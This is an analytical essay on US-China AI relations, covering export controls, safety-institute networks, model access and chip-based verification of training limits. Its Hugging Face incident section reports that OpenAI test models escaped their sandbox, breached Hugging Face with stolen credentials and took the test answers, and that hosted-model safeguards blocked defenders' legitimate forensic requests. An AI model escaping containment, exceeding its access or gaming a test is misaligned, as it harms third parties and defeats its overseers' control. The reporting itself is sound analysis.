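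The US Bureau of Industry and Security added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to its Entity List on 25 March 2025. BAAI had helped to host the International Dialogue in Beijing a year earlier, and its researchers were among the founders of China's new AI safety network in February. *Additions to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) says that BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support military modernisation and had developed large models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice does not set out the evidence. BAAI called the decision a "mistake" (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*) and cited in its defence its published research and its part in international safety dialogues (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). The allegations and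 BAAI's defence could both be true, because an institute can take part in safety talks and also do military work, as some American AI companies do.

Suppliers need a licence to provide either organisation with any item covered by US export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. BAAI's listing also applies to certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

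Researchers can still have some contact with listed institutions. Export rules generally do not cover fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers intend to publish. The University of Cincinnati's *Restricted Party Guidance* (2024) tells staff that they may usually collaborate on such research with a visitor from a listed institution who holds a valid US visa. The visitor may not send data, equipment or materials home.

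If an American team and BAAI wanted to study whether models behave differently when they detect a test, they could discuss published methods and write a paper together. But the Americans would probably need a licence to send BAAI unpublished test software or a server, and would probably not get one. That would rule out much of the work in a joint safety evaluation.

Many researchers would stop well before that point. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* tells staff to establish, before any work with a listed organisation, whether the project counts as fundamental research, what it would transfer and which other prohibitions apply. Northwestern University's *Restricted Party/Denied Entity FAQs* (2025) warns that working with restricted parties raises a researcher's "risk profile", and that federal funders run foreign-influence reviews even on fundamental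 research. Young scientists who depend on federal grants therefore have good reason to choose other co-authors.

Organisations can also misread the rules. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published a handbook on 23 March 2026 that linked to a broad US sanctions database and appeared to exclude everyone in it, including Huawei and SenseTime. Four days later the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now bars only those on the much narrower list of "Specially Designated Nationals", because US law treats peer review as a service that Americans may not provide to them.

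The Chinese reaction outlasted the ban. Baptista reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, stopped funding trips to the conference and redirected the money to domestic events or ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics". Even after the apology, it refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists. One Chinese researcher told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because it might look politically incorrect. China had contributed more papers than the United States to the previous year's conference, so the boycott meant that Chinese scientists lost an audience and the conference lost their work.

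### Safety institutes and rival groupings

In November 2024, governments started their own network for testing AI, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China, which had attended the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, and signed its declaration. Because China is excluded, its evaluators miss the routine work of agreeing how to run tests and comparing results. American officials now say they want this kind of contact through the new dialogue.

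China also had no equivalent institute when the network began. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network started three months later, with researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and remains a loose coalition. Two of its members have direct government ties, which makes some Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view. Those ties could also be an advantage in a safety exchange between governments.

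The US has no obvious counterpart agency. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that December the international network also dropped "safety" from its name. The Asia Society lists nine American agencies and departments involved in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for discussing risk reduction with China. In China, responsibility is split among at least as many ministries and agencies. Even if China joined the network, it would therefore be unclear which officials should attend and whether they could act on what they learned.

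The United States and China are each forming a wider international grouping. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI with partners such as Japan and South Korea. Roytburg reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has no major Western democracy among its founding members and presents itself to developing countries as a way to share AI technology.

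Xi had already promoted WAICO at the APEC summit in late 2025, before Pax Silica existed, so it probably did not begin as a response to Pax Silica, although Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as one. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, while WAICO deals with access to AI and the rules for it. Neither replaces the institutes' network as a place to compare tests, but a country that depends on Pax Silica for chips and WAICO for cheap models may find it harder to host both sides.

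Some countries still have strong scientific links with both the United States and China. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had moved closer to both American and Chinese AI research, while Britain and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China. Singapore had moved towards China and away from the United States in research, yet it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus.

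### Access to American models

Safety researchers also need models to study. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

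Chinese users still benefit when a participant repairs open-source software that everyone runs. They get no such help with software that only Chinese banks or power companies use. Giving them Mythos would help them repair that software too, but they could also use it to find flaws in American networks, and Anthropic could not easily tell which they were doing. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access would be useful for defence but too politically toxic in Washington even to put on the agenda.

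The US government then restricted models directly. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control order limiting foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from all public users. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

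The June order limited access for foreigners in general, while the chip controls target China and other countries of concern. Unlike most chip licensing, it also affected Americans, who lost access to Fable when Anthropic withdrew it. A company can choose where it ships chips, but an online model serves users everywhere at once, and checking each user's nationality is much harder.

### The Hugging Face incident

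Commentators often cite an event in July 2026 as proof that the United States and China need each other's AI. The two companies involved have described the event in some detail.

According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its database.

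Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. With it, they established the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days.

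Xiao writes that the Chinese model helped to contain the agent, and Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) says that Hugging Face used it to detect and respond to the breach. Hugging Face itself credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis but describes the containment separately, saying that staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI, however, says that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction" with open-source models when the two companies made contact. The analysis probably helped staff decide which credentials to replace, but neither company's account shows that the Chinese model stopped the attack.

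This was also not cooperation between the two countries in the usual sense, because Z.ai did not have to take part or even know about it. The company had been on the Entity List for 18 months, but a listing restricts what Americans may supply to a company and does not stop them from downloading its models.

Sherman mainly argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face without the tool it used. The incident supports that, but it does not show that only a Chinese model would have worked. The problem was the safeguards on hosted models, and another capable open-weight model might have done the job. OpenAI has since addressed the same problem differently, by giving Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted security teams. Open weights do have an advantage in an emergency because defenders can use them without anyone's approval, although attackers can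 too.

### Sharing safety without sharing capability

Rivals can gain from making each other's technology safer, provided the help does not also make it much more powerful. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests that the United States would probably want even an adversary to adopt a method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

Whether the United States gains from sharing a safety method with China depends on how much harm from a Chinese AI accident would cross the border. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident with a 2% chance of happening in a given year would do 1,000 units of harm to the United States, for an expected loss of 20. A method that cut the risk by a quarter would reduce that loss by 5. If the method also made Chinese AI 2% more capable, and each 1% did 1 unit of harm to the United States, sharing it would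 leave a net gain of 3. If it added 6% to capability instead, the harm would be 6 and Washington should not share it. The 2% method would also not be worth sharing if the accident did less than 400 units of harm to the United States, because most of the benefit would then stay in China.

The 25% may also be smaller in practice, because an army that considers its AI safer may give it more to do.

Nobody can measure these percentages precisely in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research, but it also did much to make chatbots useful enough to sell. Tests carry a similar risk. A set of hacking problems like the one OpenAI used can show whether a model is dangerous, but a developer can also train on it. Sheehan proposes discussing general approaches to testing when the technical details are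 too risky to share. For instance, two laboratories could compare how they decide that a model needs extra safeguards without exchanging the test questions.

The two countries could learn from each other. Americans have more experience with frontier safety research, while China has run a compulsory registration and testing system for four years. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how that system works without copying its political controls.

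Rival states have a longer record of deciding what to share about nuclear weapons. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines American decisions of this kind and argues that they depend on the technology as well as the politics. A government can share a simple safety idea by describing it, but a complex system takes practical knowledge that engineers can only pass on by working together. That requires more trust and creates more chances to reveal weapon secrets.

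The coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon illustrate the difference between sharing a safety idea and sharing the technology. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, which let the Soviet Union learn of it without seeing an American design. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not share the locks themselves. American officials worried about revealing too much, and Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their warheads. Chinese buyers have similar suspicions about American chips.

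In the 1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese counterparts on ways to guard and track nuclear material, and in July 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The following May, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended. Relations were already in crisis because American bombs had hit China's embassy in Belgrade earlier that month. The most famous alleged theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, dated from 1992 or earlier, before the laboratory programme began. The two countries later resumed work on nuclear security and opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016.

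Restrictions on research partners do the most damage to close collaboration. An American laboratory can publish a method for detecting deception in a model, and BAAI can read it the same day. But if using the method well takes weeks of joint work on unpublished software, the Entity List is an obstacle. The distillation dispute could also damage AI exchanges as the Cox Report damaged nuclear ones. One accusation that a visiting researcher had taken training secrets might end a whole programme, regardless of where the leak came from. Researchers can lower that risk by agreeing beforehand what they will exchange and publishing as much of it as they safely can.

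## How a shared chip supply chain helps monitor AI development

Scientists can publish a safety method without checking what the other country does with it, but a government that accepts a limit on AI training needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the limit too. The limits the two countries could accept therefore depend on verification, meaning how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. Most proposals rely on compute-based governance, which means regulating AI by counting, locating or limiting computing power. Such rules are easiest to check when everyone buys chips from the same few suppliers.

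### Why governments would count chips

A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to train a model. Anyone can copy algorithms and data without leaving a trace, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, along with the electricity and cooling to run them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs: outsiders can detect large clusters, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, engineers can measure processing power, and only a few companies make the hardware.

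Inspectors can use chip counts to work out how much computing a developer could have done, but they need other evidence to learn what it did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a useful model and training one for criminals can take exactly the same hardware, with only the code and data differing.

### The panopticon effect

A state that controls the hub of a network can watch that network. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. Before the First World War, for example, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

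A state may be able to monitor a network without being able to cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States can get information from internet companies but lacks the domestic institutions to shut other countries out of the internet. In the chip trade, the United States can both gather information and cut off buyers. But once it cuts off a Chinese buyer, American suppliers stop receiving that buyer's orders, and the United States loses the information those orders provided.

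The chip industry has several hubs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Companies along the chain keep records for ordinary business reasons, and governments could use them for monitoring:

- Production and sales records show how many chips exist and who first bought them.
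- Shipping and customs data show which country the chips went to.
- Published specifications give each chip's speed and power use, so an inspector can convert a number of chips into a maximum amount of computing.
- Cloud companies' customer records show who rents the chips.

Cloud records work much like the bank records used against money laundering, where governments require banks to identify their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that countries could align such rules without a formal treaty. It also notes that the comparison is weak when a company runs chips in its own building, because no intermediary can report on it.

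Researchers without legal powers have already learned a good deal about who owns AI chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it searched only for large sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Outsiders can even estimate how many chips a company supplies to a single customer's designs. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, calculated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI processors in the third quarter of 2026.

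The two governments have unequal access to this information. Washington and its allies can demand records from Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, while Beijing must rely on public sources and spies. China would also have more to check, since most of the chips are in the United States. A treaty would therefore need suppliers to open their records to both countries or to an international inspectorate. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

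### A monitoring scheme, step by step

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production and seven would keep a register of where chips are. A complete scheme could work like this:

1. Inspectors count chips at manufacture. The packaging plant gives each advanced AI chip an identity number, and inspectors compare the total with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. A plant that received memory for 100,000 processors but reported 90,000 would have to explain the difference.
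2. Owners register their chips, and report every resale or scrapping, much as car owners do.
3. Inspectors confirm that the chips are where the register puts them, by visiting or through location verification, a technical check that the chip itself supports.
4. Developers declare each large training run, including the chips, the dates and the total number of operations.
5. Inspectors compare the declarations with what the chips could have done and with evidence of what they did.

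The last step is partly to compare the computation a data centre's owner declares with what its chips could have performed. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips that could together perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and its owner declares training runs that add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The owner has to account for the other 0.5 × 10²⁶. The chips may have stood idle or served customers, but they could also have trained an undeclared model.

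### What a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

A common threshold in AI rules is 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a large training run it might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day

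10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could do this with 29,000 chips in 100 days. At about 1 megawatt (MW) per thousand chips, the data centre would draw 29 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, because a fairly small building with large cooling towers looks unusual. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from one image classifier that detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

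A cheat could stay below that level by training more slowly on fewer chips. With 9,000 chips, the same run would take about 320 days and draw 9 MW. At the speed assumed here, about 760 H200s, enough to trigger the American rule on rented chips, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations but a little over a year to perform 10²⁵.

### Shavit's 2023 proposal

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, designed an early way of checking declarations. His design assumes that developers will break the rules only if they can still appear to obey them.

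Built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the saved weights, and work with the developer to confirm that retraining from the transcript would produce them. To protect trade secrets, the developer would first hand over only hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents. Chip-producing countries would track new chips so that nobody could build a secret stockpile.

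Inspectors can probably detect a large forbidden run by checking a small random sample of registered chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer used 29,000 of them for such a run. An inspector who examines 100 chips has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 29,000 (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰), and examining 160 raises the chance to 99%. But if the 29,000 chips were never registered, checking more registered chips will not find them.

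Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features his design needs, and that governments might not be able to find them. He also described parts of the system as open technical problems.

The proposal appeared five months after the first broad US chip controls, and Shavit hoped it might make some of them unnecessary. If the two governments agreed on acceptable uses for restricted chips and could verify compliance, Washington might lift restrictions or avoid new ones. China would then have a commercial reason to accept inspections. This would satisfy American officials who worry about particular uses, such as weapons, but not those who want to slow Chinese AI as a whole.

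### Layered designs since 2025

Later designs combine several methods, so a cheater who defeats one still has to defeat the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) surveys verification options for three example policies, and a 2025 version written with Lisa Thiergart lists up to a hundred measures.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, group the methods into six layers:

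- Security features inside the chips keep a record of what the chips have done.
- Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters show how hard the chips are working, while a separate trusted computer reruns samples of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
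- Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies search for violations on their own.

If the six layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose 98% of violations. In practice, a government that controlled the chip supplier and intimidated the staff could weaken several layers at once.

The layers that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their conclusions come from published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, so the design they describe is promising but untested.

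*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, reached a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that algorithms would improve quickly, that developers could spread training across many small data centres at little cost, and that treaties might have to cover even secret military work. It concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Verification would require monitoring devices in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides had inspected and trusted to run checks without exposing secrets.

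Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. They rated the prospects as "limited" even after five years of work, because such devices move around and armies keep their workings secret. The promise of human involvement in military decisions that Bessent reported after Shenzhen would be hard to verify for the same reasons.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals concentrate on supervising chips that inspectors already know about. Hidden chips are harder to deal with because a cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain untraced even after a thorough search of records. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, they could perform more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations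 at once. They probably belong to many owners, but inspectors could not assume so.

### Why training thresholds are getting weaker

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A treaty that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed them, even with a perfect register of chips.

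On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more. Both can be right, because a threshold may still catch the largest models while missing others that are nearly as capable.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had supported a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point in California's AI law but had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible. A lower threshold covers more models but requires inspectors to look for smaller clusters. The table uses the same assumptions as the calculation for 10²⁶.

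| Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above a set number of operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. Satellites could help enforce the 10²⁷ limit but would probably miss a single cluster training at either lower limit.

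Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a rate invented for illustration. A model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years and 1,100 in three. The world's stock of AI computing power has also grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what such growth would do to a pause in frontier development. A secret project would reach the level of the paused models sooner each year, leaving the other country less time to respond.

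How developers train a model also affects its abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, can add such abilities. Developers use much of the compute in this stage to run the model, so a treaty would have to specify whether that compute counts as training.

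Kaplan suggests judging models by their tested abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new AI. Inspectors could not learn any of this from suppliers' records, so they would need access to the models and the laboratories.

A training threshold also doesn't limit how a country uses a finished model. A government could train one hacking model within the rules and then run 100,000 copies of it. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times, so chip specifications alone would have understated the change.

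Monitoring could cover both training and use if AI companies logged every job on their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and would also have companies publish the share of compute that goes to each purpose and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers.

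Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic version of their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would not withstand a determined cheat. In the supplements, they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a developer's compute, a developer with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000, enough for two 10²⁶-operation runs every 100 days.

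Auditors would also have to decide which work makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than let work that advances capabilities escape the limit. Under a US–China agreement, each country's inspectors might have to decide whether the other's experiments were safety research. They might need to see training data or model weights to do so, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has ruled out audits of both.

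## What separate hardware stacks do to monitoring

An inspector who can read the records of Nvidia, TSMC and the three large memory companies can count most of the world's AI chips. Those records cover less of China's computing power as China builds its own hardware stack, meaning the chips, memory, networking and low-level software that AI models run on. The separation is incomplete. In November 2026 a House of Representatives committee said Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. But Chinese-made chips already provide about half of the AI computing power inside China, based on figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and American suppliers have no record of where those chips are.

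### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips. Memory is Huawei's scarcest component, so Epoch AI estimated the company's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. In the table, HBM stands for high-bandwidth memory.

| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
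| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips is close to what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Epoch AI converts it into 880,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many operations per second. Nvidia's output for the year is 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's is less than 4% of that, or as much as 6% within the estimate's range. The weakest part of the estimate is the smuggling figures, which Epoch AI inferred from sharp rises in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and calls highly speculative.

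Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates about 4% of Nvidia's computing power, even assuming Huawei makes 2 million chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* estimates less than 1% of American output, but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The Institute for Progress's estimate for the whole United States is also lower than Epoch AI's for Nvidia alone, so some of the difference probably comes from how each converts between chips.

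Chinese companies' statements do not settle the matter. Eric Xu of Huawei said in September that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that market data are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). The same month, Huawei brought forward its next training chip by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*), which would mean selling 600,000 chips at $20,000 each or 1.5 million at $8,000. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims for 500,000 chips but competes with Huawei for the same factories (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

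ChinaTalk counted all the chips Chinese developers can use, including those they rent abroad. Its count of Huawei chips does not include the 950 series, which Huawei introduced this year.

| Source of computing power | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
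| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 7.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Chinese-made chips are therefore about a third of the total. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need and reached almost the same figure. ChinaTalk still claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

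The last column shows that smuggling adds more uncertainty to the count than Chinese manufacturing does. Chinese chip companies publish reports, and some plan to list their shares, while smugglers publish nothing. If China replaced its smuggled chips with its own, outsiders might know its total more precisely than they do now, as long as Beijing let the companies keep publishing.

### The limits set by equipment and memory

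CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies lithography machines and memory as China's hardest bottlenecks. Without extreme-ultraviolet scanners, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

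Memory limits how many AI chips China can make. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly, but Huawei would still produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, if it relied on Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030.

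Each bottleneck also gives monitors something to count. ASML and its competitors know how many machines they have delivered to China, and that number puts an upper limit on what Chinese factories can make. But the limit is loose. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC's advanced factories could make tens of millions of pieces of Ascend silicon a year if they made nothing else.

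Counting memory would give a tighter limit, but two recent changes make it less reliable. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower type of memory that also goes into phones, so inspectors could not treat every delivery of it as a sign of AI chips. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that Huawei also ships HBM without naming the supplier, although no Chinese company yet makes it in volume.

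### What the uncertainty could hide

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output exceeds the top of the Institute for Progress's range by 480,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 16 such runs at once. The range for all Chinese-made chips in use spans 540,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 18 runs, and the range for China's total computing power spans 3 million, enough for about 100.

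These numbers overstate the danger in some ways. The H100 calculation assumes chips achieve 40% of their top speed during training. If Huawei's chips achieved only 25%, the number of runs would fall from 16 to ten. Huawei also designed half of this year's chips mainly for running models rather than training them. A chip missing from a public estimate may also be serving customers in a well-known data centre.

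The effectiveness of a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed size depends on the absolute number of uncounted chips, so Huawei's output matters even though it makes only a few chips for every hundred that Nvidia makes. The range of estimates will also widen as production grows. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 differ by 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 200 training runs.

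### Records held by chipmakers and cloud companies

If the US and Chinese hardware stacks separated, outsiders could see sales records for Chinese chips only if Beijing shared them. Huawei, SMIC and CXMT would hold the information that Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix hold now, and Washington has no legal power to demand it from them. Outsiders already know less about chip owners in China than about those elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 1.12 million chips to China but not to any particular company.

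If Beijing did agree, China's chip industry would be fairly easy to inspect because it too has only a few advanced factories. Scher suggests stationing inspectors and cameras in chip factories, interviewing employees and documenting every transfer of components. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes instruments on the production line to catch a factory that under-reports its production, and checks on purchases of materials and equipment to catch one that runs undeclared machines. Inspectors would have to do all this in two separate industries, and Huawei is adding factories of its own.

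Customer checks at cloud companies work wherever the operator answers to a government that will share what it learns. When a developer rents from Alibaba in China, its records stay there, but an operator that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia holds its customers' records and needs American permission to buy more chips. More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate is rented abroad, and ChinaTalk argues that requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would show the American government how China uses it. The Biden administration proposed this requirement in January 2024, but the government had not adopted it when ChinaTalk published. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing served Chinese firms, and none provided a figure.

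The remote-access rule of November 2026 could therefore end a way of monitoring Chinese training that American officials had never properly used. Developers who lose access to foreign data centres will move what work they can to China, where American officials cannot ask for customer records. The move would be slow because the rented chips would stay abroad, and replacing them would take more than a year of Huawei's entire output. Until then, Chinese developers would train less, so there would also be less training to monitor.

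The rule could instead give Washington more information, because an operator that applies for a licence has to explain whom it serves. The Commerce Department would know more than it did before the rule if it granted many licences on condition that operators report large training runs, but if it refuses nearly all applications, the customers will leave and it will lose information about them.

It is uncertain how much frontier training happens in these foreign data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for the largest runs, because long-distance connections cause delays. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are a bigger obstacle. But Moonshot expects that it would need twice as long between models without foreign computing, which suggests that at least one leading developer depends on it for training.

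### Features built into the chips

An AI chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a record of each job, so that inspectors can later confirm which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced the kind of security features this would need. Such records show most clearly what a chip has done, but inspectors must trust whoever designed and made the chip.

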